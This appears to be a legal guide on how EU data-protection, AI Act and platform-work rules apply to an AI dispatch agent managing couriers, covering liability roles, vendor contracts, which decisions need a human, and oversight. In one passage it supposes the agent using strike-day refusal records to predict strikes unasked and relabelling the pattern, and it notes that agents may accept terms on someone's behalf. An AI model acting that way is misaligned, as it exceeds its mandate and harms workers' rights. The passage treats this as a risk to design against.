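*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026), by the Spanish data-protection authority, the AEPD, gives the fullest official account of these roles for agents. It treats an agent as a means of processing data, like any other software. The organisation that decides the purposes and means of the processing is the controller, however independently the agent works. The AEPD traces an agent's behaviour to its developers, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets its goals.

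The AEPD recommends imagining people doing the agent's work. Its example is an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar and books the travel. An office assistant or an outside travel agency could do this, and the data-protection analysis would be the same. For the delivery company, the equivalent of the dispatch agent is an outside dispatch office. The office would be a processor, and the company would answer for a suspension based on the wrong courier's records. The AEPD also lists shifting all responsibility to users or human supervisors among the threats an organisation must manage. The company could therefore not pass the blame to the depot manager who missed the error among 5,000 assignments a day.

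The guide covers only data protection and does not bind courts. The vendor keeps its own duties as a provider under the AI Act, whatever the controller does.

*Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, reads the Spanish guide as a signal that more autonomy does not mean less legal responsibility. It sees the same message in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's warning of 12 February 2026. That warning concerned the security risks of giving broad access to agents such as OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant that people can connect to their own accounts. It therefore supports the Spanish position mainly by implying that an organisation that grants the access has to deal with the consequences. An answer in the Dutch parliamentary papers, available on the site 1848, cites the warning and adds that it may become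 unclear who is responsible for an assistant's actions.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, holds that organisations remain fully responsible. Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* reports that it also counts unclear controller and processor roles among the new risks. These positions are compatible because the rule that somebody must be responsible is clear, but the facts that show who decided what may be scattered across several firms. Thirty experts at a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026 reached much the same conclusion. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports their view that the law assigns duties to roles that do not match the way an agent's work passes between companies.

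### Events that change a role

A company can take on a new role without signing anything. Under the AI Act, three events turn a customer, reseller or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system, according to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. Like the other high-risk duties, this rule applies to employment uses from 2 December 2027.

**Rebranding.** The delivery company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the dispatch agent. This is the only one of the three events for which Article 25 expressly lets the parties allocate the duties differently by contract. A company that wants its logo on the app should settle that allocation before adding the logo.

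**Substantial modification.** *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. Its HR department then uses the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. If the vendor did not foresee these changes in its original assessment, the retailer probably becomes the provider. The answer is less clear if the department only adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings page. A broader original assessment leaves customers more room to reconfigure the tool without becoming the provider, so a buyer should ask which settings the vendor assessed. The section on updates covers what counts as substantial in practice.

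The customer takes a system that was not high-risk and uses it for a purpose on the high-risk list. This can happen without any change to the software.

After any of these events, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still help its successor. The 2026 amendment states that this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

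Under the GDPR, a processor that uses the data for its own ends becomes a controller for that use. If the vendor trains its next product on the couriers' messages, it therefore needs its own legal ground and must inform the couriers. Some messages mention injuries, which makes a legal ground much harder to find. The AEPD accepts that such reuse may sometimes be lawful but expects the original controller to check the supplier's terms for it. It is also wary of suppliers that ask users for consent through their own interface, because users may not realise whom the consent concerns.

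Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a customer that substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if it then makes the product available on the market. A company that alters an agent and uses it only in its own offices does not meet this condition, although the same alteration may make it a provider under the AI Act. The delivery company's app is a harder case because it goes to 200 self-employed couriers, who are legally separate businesses. Supplying a product for business use can count as making it available, even if it is free. A company that rewrites the vendor's app should therefore assume that it may take on the manufacturer's duties.

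### A performance score on a general assistant

The delivery company also licenses a general-purpose assistant for its office staff from a different vendor. The depot manager connects it to the delivery records and has it score each of the 500 workers from 0 to 100 every Friday, based on lateness, declined jobs and customer ratings. Team leaders look at the lowest scores when they decide on warnings.

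The assistant was not high-risk when the delivery company bought it. It now evaluates workers' performance, which is on the high-risk list, and the exemption for minor tasks is unavailable because it profiles them. The company becomes the provider because it changed the assistant's purpose. It needs a risk-management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment, a CE mark and an entry in the EU database, and it keeps its duties as deployer. Schnurr reaches the same conclusion about a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general assistant, and stresses that the new purpose triggers the change in role, not a technical change.

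Which company is the provider depends partly on whether the assistant's vendor consistently excluded high-risk uses, as the European Commission's draft guidelines expect. If the vendor did not, it may have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and the delivery company only the deployer. If the vendor did exclude them, the delivery company is the provider, and the exclusion may also release the vendor from its duty to help. The delivery company would then have to document a system whose inner workings it cannot see, so in practice it would probably have to give up the score.

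It is also unclear how much use it takes to change a system's purpose. Schnurr describes HR staff who rank candidates by hand but ask an assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees, and warns that a low threshold would turn a great many ordinary customers into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, supported the series in which the paper appeared and have an interest in the answer, but the warning is sound. A workable rule would distinguish a single question from a standing arrangement. The Friday score has a fixed method, a data connection and a schedule, and it feeds into warnings, so it would count as a change of purpose under any plausible threshold.

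The company's responsibilities under the other laws change less. It was already the controller under the GDPR, and it must now tell the workers about the score. It is also running an automated monitoring system under the Platform Work Directive. Calculating the score with a fixed formula in a spreadsheet would probably avoid the AI Act, but not the GDPR or the directive.

### Why an employer cannot contract out of its duties

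The delivery company's contract with the vendor can require the vendor to reimburse the company for losses, but it binds only those two parties, so a courier whose account the agent wrongly suspended still has a claim against the company. Rules on working time, dismissal and consultation are mandatory, and in most countries workers cannot waive these protections by contract.

Under the 1989 framework directive on safety at work, an employer who brings in outside safety experts remains responsible for safety. Under the directive on collective redundancies, an employer whose parent company decided on the redundancies cannot defend a failure to consult by saying that the parent withheld the information. No equivalent provision exists for AI vendors, but a court could well reason the same way when an employer tells its works council that the vendor will not explain the agent.

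Contract wording cannot settle a courier's employment status either. Arthur Cox's *A Practical Roadmap For Employer Compliance With The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) advises Irish employers to remove contract terms that do not match how the work is done in practice. For example, a clause saying couriers are free to decline jobs is weak evidence of self-employment if the agent marks them down for declining.

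### What the vendor must supply

The delivery company keeps the duties, but the vendor has much of the knowledge needed to meet them, so the contract has to require the vendor to share it. The company can already demand some of it by law.

| What the delivery company must be able to do | What the contract should require from the vendor | Does the law already require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a cancelled shift to a courier | The data and criteria behind each decision, in plain words | Partly: from December 2027 the vendor must supply instructions that help customers interpret the output |
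| Answer requests to see or delete data | Search, export and deletion across logs and the agent's memory | Yes, as help from a processor under the GDPR |
| Tell workers who receives their data | A current list of sub-processors and countries | Yes, under the GDPR |
| Consult staff before a change | Early notice of updates, including a new language model | Only where a new sub-processor is involved |
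| Stop or reverse the agent's actions | Working controls, and training in their use | From December 2027 for the controls |
| Keep data to the agreed purpose | No training on workplace data without a separate agreement | Yes, for a processor |
| Change vendor | Return of data and decision records in a usable format | For personal data |

The fourth row is the weakest point because an employer may need months to consult a works council, while a vendor can replace the language model overnight. The AI Act requires written agreements on information and technical access between the vendor and its own suppliers, but not between the vendor and the employer. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but only for those supplier contracts. The delivery company therefore has to negotiate its own terms with the vendor, and it has the most leverage before it signs.

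The vendor in turn can safely promise only what its suppliers have promised it. If the model company gives 30 days' notice before it retires a model, a vendor that offers its customers 90 days is taking a risk. When the effects on people are serious, the AEPD recommends looking beyond the paperwork by running tests and studying incidents that other controllers have reported.

### Agents that call other companies' agents

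One Saturday night the dispatch agent is short of couriers and asks a partner firm's agent to take twelve deliveries. On the way it consults several outside services. The AEPD's approach gives each of them a role according to what it receives and decides:

- A traffic service that is asked only about congestion, with nothing that identifies a courier, has no role under the GDPR.
- A translation service that receives a courier's message is a processor.
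- An insurer that receives an accident report is a controller in its own right.
- A firm that runs the whole agent for the company is a processor, and the services it relies on to handle the data are its sub-processors.

The partner firm is the deployer of its own agent and the controller of its own couriers' data. It may also become an intermediary under the Platform Work Directive by carrying out orders for the delivery company's app. The firms' agents could create that relationship in seconds, without either firm's lawyers knowing. The AEPD warns that agents may accept contract terms or give consent on someone's behalf. The delivery company should therefore let its agent approach only firms that have signed a framework contract with it.

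The AI Act is harder to apply to such chains. The vendor needs a written agreement with every third party whose tools or services its high-risk system uses, and the exception for free and open-source tools does not extend to general-purpose models. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that an agent may not connect to a web service until it is running, and that the service's operator may never learn that it is part of a high-risk system. Many such services are free of charge, but few are open source, so the exception rarely helps. It is unclear whether the duty covers these services. Until the AI Office clarifies this, the safe course is to restrict the agent to services whose operators have signed an agreement.

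A vendor that accesses its model through a cloud provider may have no contract with the model company. Under the GDPR, a processor must pass its data-protection duties on to each sub-processor and remains liable to the controller if a sub-processor fails to meet them. Article 25 of the AI Act has no comparable rule requiring suppliers to pass duties on to their own suppliers.

Even a complete set of contracts may not show who caused a mistake. In Schnurr's paper on modification, a hospital links four AI systems from different vendors. One vendor improves its risk score for elderly patients, and the downstream systems start to perform worse because their makers tested them on the old scores. Each vendor has complied. Similarly, a new version of a traffic forecast could lead the dispatch agent to set tighter arrival times, and the couriers would get more lateness flags. Jenkins and colleagues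 call for models that record each participant's legal role, what it controls, what evidence it holds, and when a duty passes to someone else. The delivery company could start with a one-page register of this information. It should own the register because it is the only party that both has legal duties to the couriers and can see the whole chain.

### Agents that employees bring in

Employees also connect their own agents to work accounts. The AEPD calls this "BYOAgentic", for "build your own agentic", after the older habit of bringing one's own phone to work. Ready-made kits make it easy to build an agent that seems to work, without anyone from IT or data protection seeing it.

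The employer is usually responsible for the result. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* describes an employee of a medical practice who entered patients' data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules. The practice still had to deal with a data breach. The same would be true if the depot manager let a private agent read the couriers' messages, because the company is the controller of those messages and has to secure them against its own staff's shortcuts. An employee who takes the data for private purposes may also become a controller, but the company is still responsible for keeping the data secure.

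Responsibility is less certain under the AI Act. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. If the manager ranks couriers with a private agent that the company has forbidden and blocked, the manager might be the deployer, and might even become the provider by giving the agent a new purpose. Legislators presumably did not intend a depot manager to prepare a conformity assessment, so an authority would more likely ask whether the company knew of the practice and benefited from the rankings. If team leaders acted on the rankings, the company would struggle to argue that the agent ran outside its authority.

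The company must also take measures to support employees who work with AI in learning about it. Before the European Union's 2026 amendment, it had to ensure that these employees understood AI. A rule against private agents works better if the company also offers an approved one and IT blocks unknown software from connecting to mailboxes and delivery records.

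## Deciding which decisions the agent may take alone

With the roles settled, the delivery company has to decide how much the dispatch agent may do without a person. No single law answers this, but together the laws sort the agent's actions into four classes:

- forbidden actions, which stay unlawful even if a manager approves them
- reserved decisions, which a person must take, although the agent may prepare them
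- automatic decisions, which the agent may take alone if the person affected can ask for a review
- free actions, which carry no right to a review

A decision's class depends on what happens to the worker, so one function, such as assigning deliveries, can fall into several classes. The agent may decide alone to give a delivery to the nearer of two couriers, but a person must decide whether to stop offering a courier any deliveries for a week.

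### Forbidden uses

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice, a face or a typing rhythm. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3% of the people surveyed in British telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with software that rates emotional tone. Union representatives say the scores can change variable pay by up to 40%. An employer in the EU may not use software that infers emotions from its employees' voices, but it could probably use software that rates only the written transcript, because text is not biometric data.

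For people who work through platforms, the rule is wider. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

- process any personal data on a person's emotional or psychological state
- process data on private conversations, including those with other couriers or their representatives
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
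- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union or going on strike
- infer ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, religion, disability, health, union membership or sexual orientation
- identify someone by searching a database of other people's biometric data

A platform may still compare a courier's selfie with an earlier photo of them if data-protection law allows it. A courier's consent does not lift any of the bans. The European Parliament and Council add in the preamble that platforms should not rely on consent to process couriers' data at all, because couriers often cannot refuse without harming their position.

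The ban on emotional data is hard to obey when an agent reads free text. If a courier writes that she can't cope with tonight's shift, her message contains data on her psychological state, and on a literal reading the agent breaks the law by processing it. A court might accept the agent reading the message to cancel the shift, but would probably not accept it storing the message and using it for next week's rota. The vendor should have the agent pass such messages to a person and keep them out of its memory. The filter that recognises these messages still has to process them, so a small conflict with the law's wording remains as long as couriers can write freely.

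An agent can also use data in a forbidden way that nobody asked for. If told to forecast staff shortages, the dispatch agent might use records of which couriers refused jobs on the last two strike days to predict the next strike. Instructing it not to do so is weak protection, because the agent may find the same pattern and label it as something else. The company should instead withhold the data the agent would need, and should also switch off location tracking when a courier logs out.

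The two bans treat safety differently. A camera that warns a van driver who is falling asleep may be lawful under the AI Act, which has a safety exception. The directive has no such exception, and tiredness may count as health information. A platform that wants such a camera should consult its data-protection authority first.

### Decisions that a person must take about couriers

Under Article 10(5) of the directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a courier's account or contract, and any other decision of equivalent detriment. Under the preamble, restriction covers any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. A platform therefore cannot avoid the rule by leaving an account open but sending it no work.

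Taken to its extreme, that definition would cover every delivery that goes to someone else, and a person would have to approve all 5,000 assignments a day. The legislators cannot have meant this, since they also regulate automated assignment and give people a right to have it explained. A workable distinction is whether the agent chooses between couriers for one job or excludes a courier from being chosen. The agent may cancel tonight's shift for the courier whose bicycle chain snapped, because she reported the problem herself and can work again tomorrow. Blocking her until she sent a photo of the repaired bicycle would be a restriction, and a person would have to decide it.

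The directive makes no exception for emergencies. If the agent flags a courier's account as possibly stolen at three in the morning, a person still has to lock it, so the company needs somebody on call. Meanwhile, the agent could prompt the user to log in again, which the real courier can do in a minute.

The agent may propose a suspension, because the directive expressly covers systems that "support" decisions. The person who decides must have the competence, training and authority to overrule the agent. The section on human oversight covers how that person should work.

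### The general rule in Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 protects everyone, including employees whose employer is not a platform. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the worker does not object.

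There are three exceptions. A company may take such a decision automatically if:

1. the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
2. EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards
3. the person has given explicit consent

When the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

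Consent rarely works in employment because employees depend on the employer, and few laws authorise automated management decisions. The company will therefore usually have to show that automation is necessary for the contract. Turki (2026) explains in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that, under current law, an equally effective human alternative can count against necessity, so the number of decisions matters. If a dispatcher needed one minute for each of the 5,000 daily assignments, they would take 83 hours a day, the work of more than ten full-time dispatchers, and the company can plausibly argue that automation is necessary. That argument fails for the four suspensions a week, which would take half a working day at an hour each.

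It is less clear which assignments affect a courier significantly. A single delivery worth a few euros probably does not, but a pattern of assignments that halves a courier's weekly income surely does. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to give drivers meaningful information about certain automated decision-making systems. The Uber drivers had asked about matching, pricing and ratings. A delivery company should therefore treat its assignment function as falling under Article 22, even if no single assignment does.

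In a related case that Turki describes, four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. An employee clicking "approve" is therefore not enough by itself to take a decision out of Article 22.

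### SCHUFA: when a recommendation is already the decision

The agent's vendor may reply that its product only makes recommendations. The leading judgment on that defence is *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). Lawyers call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose score was at issue.

A lender refused a loan to a consumer, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose its data and delete some of it, but SCHUFA declined to reveal how it weighted the factors in its score. The data-protection authority of the state of Hesse took no further action, so OQ sued, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* recounts SCHUFA's argument that it merely assisted its customers, which would mean that only the lender took the decision.

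The CJEU disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* points to the underlying finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's further reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumvention of Article 22.

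The dispatch agent's situation is similar, but SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and a consumer who asked the bank about the score would have learned little. Here the delivery company controls both the proposal and the final decision, so a courier can address one company about everything. An employer could make the weak argument that the judgment applies only where two companies split the decision, because the CJEU tied its reasoning to the circumstances of the case. But the judges wanted to stop an organisation from avoiding Article 22 by inserting a formal step between the software and the person, such as a manager who approves everything.

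If the depot manager receives 200 proposed suspensions a year and rejects two, the proposals determine the outcome in 99% of cases, about as firmly as the score did. If the manager rejects fifty, it is much harder to say that the software decides. The CJEU set no percentage, and a high approval rate does not prove a breach, since the agent may be good at finding serious cases. The question is whether the manager looked at the evidence, heard the courier and could have decided otherwise. A company with a 99% approval rate should expect to have to prove all three.

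The judgment affects the lateness flags more than the suspensions. The agent raises about 60 flags a day, far more than anyone reviews carefully, and none of them causes immediate harm. But if three flags in a month nearly always lead to a warning, the warning draws strongly on the flags, and a court could treat the third flag as the decision. To avoid this, the company can have a person check each flag before it goes on the record, or have the manager who considers a warning look into the late arrivals afresh. The second option takes less work because warnings are rarer than flags.

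If the vendor pooled data from several customers into a reliability score that followed couriers from one delivery firm to the next, it would be in SCHUFA's position. It would be a controller that takes automated decisions itself, and it would need an exception under Article 22 for each of them.

### No ban on automated dismissal in the AI Act

The AI Act lists dismissal as a high-risk use, but it does not forbid a system to dismiss anyone. It requires oversight by competent people who can intervene, but does not require a person to take each decision. The act comes closest to that for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for dismissal.

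A vendor could therefore get a CE mark for an agent that sends dismissal letters by itself, as long as a person could stop it. Customers who used it this way would still break Article 22 of the GDPR in nearly every case. The AI Act also allows the EU and member states to keep or adopt laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI.

National dismissal law already determines much of what an agent may do alone, though it doesn't mention AI. In Germany, a dismissal must be in writing and signed on paper, so an email or a message in the app has no effect. If the company has a works council, the employer must also consult it before every dismissal and state the reasons, or the dismissal is void. The works council has a week to respond to an ordinary dismissal and three days for a summary one. An employer who can only tell the works council that the agent proposed the dismissal has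 probably not given reasons.

In France, the employer must invite the employee by letter to an interview at least five working days later. After the interview, it must wait at least two working days before sending the dismissal letter, which has to state the reasons. Mistakes have milder consequences than in Germany. If the employer had a good reason but skipped a step, the employee usually gets at most one month's pay in compensation.

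In both countries the agent may collect the evidence and draft the letters. The rules require a person to sign, meet the employee or speak to the works council, and each of these steps gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. They do not guarantee that the person who signs has thought about the decision. They also barely cover decisions less serious than dismissal, such as assigning a bad shift pattern or quietly cutting overtime.

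### Automatic decisions and the right to a review

When the agent assigns deliveries and shifts by itself, couriers have rights under Article 11 of the directive. They can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system has taken or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to clarify it. According to the preamble, this also applies when the system makes no decision, so a courier who received no offers all evening can ask why.

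If the courier asks for a review, the company must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. The company must give a written statement of reasons for some decisions even if the courier doesn't ask, no later than the day they take effect. These include suspensions, refusals to pay and anything that affects the essential aspects of the contract.

The company's deadline for correcting a decision can pass before its deadline for replying to the courier. It has two weeks from the courier's request to reply, but if the decision infringed the courier's rights, it must correct the decision within two weeks of making it. A courier who complains on the tenth day could lawfully receive a reply on the twenty-fourth, ten days after the correction deadline. A company that waits for complaints may therefore already be late when it discovers a mistake. Where correction is no longer possible, for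 example because the shift is over, the company owes compensation.

Free actions are those with no significant effect on anyone, such as suggesting a route, reminding a courier to charge the van or telling a customer when a parcel will arrive. The agent may take them without anyone's approval, and the company need not offer a review of them. The company must still tell couriers which categories of automated decision affect them in any way. The Article 7 bans also apply, so the agent may not, for example, choose the tone of a reminder by guessing the courier's mood.

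### The courier and the employee

The vendor also sells the dispatch agent to a furniture maker, which uses it to assign shifts and tasks to 120 warehouse employees. The furniture maker is not a platform, because no customer orders an individual's work from it. Different rules therefore apply to the same software depending on whom it manages.

| Protection | Self-employed courier | Employed courier | Warehouse employee |
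|---|---|---|---|
| A person must decide on suspension or termination | Yes, under the directive | Yes, under the directive | Only through Article 22 and national law |
| Written reply to a request for review within two weeks | Yes, with one exception | Yes | No; a right under the GDPR to contest some decisions |
| Ban on data about mood | Any personal data | Any personal data | Biometric data only |
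| Ban on undue pressure through the system | No | Yes | General safety law |
| Employer needs an accepted reason to end the relationship | Usually not | In most countries | In most countries |

The exception in the second row is for "business users" under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms, meaning traders who offer goods or services to consumers through an intermediary. Article 11 does not apply to them, and that regulation's weaker complaint rules apply instead. The couriers here are probably not business users, because the company itself sells the delivery to the customer and fixes the price, so a courier offers nothing to the consumer directly. Even a business user keeps the right to a human decision, because the exception covers only Article 11.

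The self-employed courier is thus better protected against automated decisions than the warehouse employee, although employment law usually favours employees. A manager must decide whether to suspend the courier. If the furniture maker's agent takes a warehouse employee off the weekend rota for a month, the employee must first show that the decision was solely automated and had a significant effect. Once a person has decided, the courier loses this advantage. The manager can usually close the courier's account for any reason the contract allows, whereas the furniture maker needs grounds that a labour court would accept. Employed couriers have both kinds of protection, because the directive leaves national disciplinary and dismissal procedures intact.

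The gap affects many more people than the number of AI agents suggests. In an OECD survey that Stan (2026) cites in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, the share of firms that discipline workers through software was 67% in the United States and 4% in Europe. The AI Act may never cover the majority of such programs, even after 2027, because they do not count as AI. Few European employers seem to have handed discipline to software so far, but monitoring is more widespread. In an October survey of smaller and mid-sized EU companies, 42% said they used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses.

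### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package on data law, separate from the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. That amendment is already in force. Under the proposal, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. Turki writes that showing a human alternative existed would no longer be enough to defeat the employer's argument.

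Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tested the package for the European Trade Union Institute by applying it to four workplace cases that workers or regulators had won. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger position in the deactivation case under the package, because it could have called automated fraud detection necessary for its contract with the drivers. Liberties, a civil-rights organisation, expects the package to lead to more intensive use of automated decisions. The Commission describes the package as simplification and estimates that it will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

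The institute's conclusion is plausible, but Uber would still have had to show that deactivating drivers without human involvement was necessary for the contract. Drivers would also have kept their rights to human intervention and to a hearing, and Uber had not heard them. The package would have a larger effect on decisions that companies make in great numbers, such as shift changes, where employers would no longer have to argue about whether dispatchers could do the work. It would also let employers resist requests for personal data made for other purposes, such as gathering evidence for a dispute, and workers who cannot see the data will struggle to prove that no person was involved in a decision.

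Article 10(5) of the directive would still require a human decision for couriers even if Article 22 changes, so the change would widen the gap in protection between couriers and the warehouse employee.

The proposal is not law. The Council, where the governments negotiate, had a draft compromise in February (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). In June the file had not reached the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, and Parliament was still discussing it in mid-November. Companies should design for the current Article 22, because an agent that meets its stricter test would also meet the looser one.

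### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission plans to address the gap for ordinary employees with a Quality Jobs Act. It had not adopted a proposal by 3 December 2026, when Avanti's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* (2026) reported that it was preparing to present one that month. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The stated aims are more transparent, "human-centred" automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring. The consultation does not commit the Commission to a rule like Article 10(5). According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the Commission had not confirmed as of August whether it would propose one directive or several.

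A year ago, the European Parliament asked for legislation in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution with recommendations to the Commission. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, reported that the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) welcomed the vote and cited unfair automated dismissals. ETUC's *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action* calls for a directive on the principle of "human-in-control". Finnish unions also want workers to have a say before an employer introduces a system, according to Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026). Unions differ in how much weight they give the subject. When 800 workers rallied in Brussels on 1 December, the construction federation EFBWW and its counterparts for food and transport said they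 would judge the act by its rules on subcontracting and labour intermediaries.

Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano, two scholars of labour law, make the most detailed case for new rules. A system can comply with data-protection law and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules, argue Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. They want the act to cover every sector and technology, whether or not the software counts as AI. Their list includes:

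- risk assessments before and during use
- bans on intrusive surveillance and on monitoring union activity
- a right to independent human review
- a duty to suspend harmful systems
- responsibility for employers even when a vendor supplies the software, with vendors also accountable for flawed systems

They also want unions to bargain over the design of a system, since workers who hear about it shortly before installation can change little. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting the workers preserved the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

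Employers have put more emphasis on competitiveness. FES's *The future of quality jobs and workplace AI regulation for innovation* describes a conference where speakers from the Romanian employers' confederation Concordia and the European Digital SME Alliance argued that good jobs depend on strong companies, which need investment in skills and dialogue with workers. Employers can also reasonably object that the AI Act's high-risk duties have not yet started, so a further law would come before anyone knows how well they work. That is a good reason to avoid duplicating the duties on documentation and risk management, but it does little to justify leaving out a rule on human decisions, because the AI Act will not contain one even when it applies in full.

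Employees would have to wait in any case. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws passed five years later. At that pace, a warehouse employee would not gain the courier's right to a human decision until the end of 2031. The furniture maker could adopt the rule now at little cost, since a person would already be making most of these decisions to comply with Article 22.

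### The dispatch agent's actions, sorted

The table applies the rules as they stand in December 2026 and assumes that the country has implemented the directive. Where the law is uncertain, the table gives the stricter class. For the warehouse, "deliveries" means tasks and "account" means access to shifts.

| Action | Class for couriers | Main reason | Warehouse employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer mood from a voice | Forbidden | AI Act, Article 5; directive, Article 7 | Forbidden |
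| Infer mood from written messages | Forbidden | Directive, Article 7 | No outright ban; hard to justify under the GDPR |
| Read private chats | Forbidden | Directive, Article 7 | Almost always unlawful |
| Predict strikes or union activity from personal data | Forbidden | Directive, Article 7 | Almost always unlawful |
| Track location after work | Forbidden | Directive, Article 7 | Almost always unlawful |
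| Suspend or close an account | Reserved; the agent may propose | Directive, Article 10(5) | Reserved under Article 22 GDPR |
| Withhold all deliveries for a period | Reserved | Directive, Article 10(5) | Reserved under Article 22 GDPR |
| End the contract | Reserved | Directive, Article 10(5); national law for employees | Reserved under Article 22 GDPR and national law |
| Refuse payment for completed work | Reserved | Probably of equivalent detriment | Reserved; wage law also applies |
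| Issue a formal warning | Reserved; the agent may propose | Article 22 GDPR, as a precaution | Reserved; national disciplinary rules also apply |
| Assign deliveries | Automatic with review | Article 22 GDPR; directive, Article 11 | Automatic with review |
| Assign or cancel a single shift | Automatic with review | Article 22 GDPR; directive, Article 11 | Automatic with review, within working-time rules |
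| Flag lateness | Automatic with review, if no sanction follows from flags alone | SCHUFA; directive, Article 11 | Automatic with review, on the same condition |
| Suggest routes and send reminders | Free | No significant effect | Free |
| Tell customers when a parcel will arrive | Free | No significant effect; customers must be able to tell it is a machine | Not relevant |

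## Designing human oversight that works

The delivery company needs people both for the decisions a person must take and for those the agent may take alone, but the jobs are different. A manager has to make up their own mind about each of the four suspensions the agent proposes every week. Somebody also has to watch the software that makes 5,000 assignments a day, notice when it goes wrong and be able to stop it. EU law uses "human oversight" loosely enough to cover both jobs, so a company can easily staff one and forget the other.

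### What each law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act is a duty on the vendor, which must build the agent so that the people in charge can oversee it. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what those people must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
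- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* shows that the delivery company, for its part, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them (Article 26(2)). Otherwise it may organise its staff as it likes. Articles 14 and 26 apply to employment uses from 2 December 2027. A draft European standard will turn Article 14 into technical requirements, but Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 it had not yet reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders comment. Meanwhile, vendors can consult the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI.

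The GDPR has no staffing rule, but Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so it matters whether a person took part in the individual decision. The AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* takes its test from guidelines by the EU's data-protection authorities. Under that test, the person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. They need the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) develops the test using research, a few court decisions and its own staff's experience. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version also requires assessors to weigh relevant factors that the algorithm never received.

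Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to oversee their automated systems continuously and provide enough staff to do it. Those staff need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for using that authority. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how the systems' decisions affect people.

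| | AI Act | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
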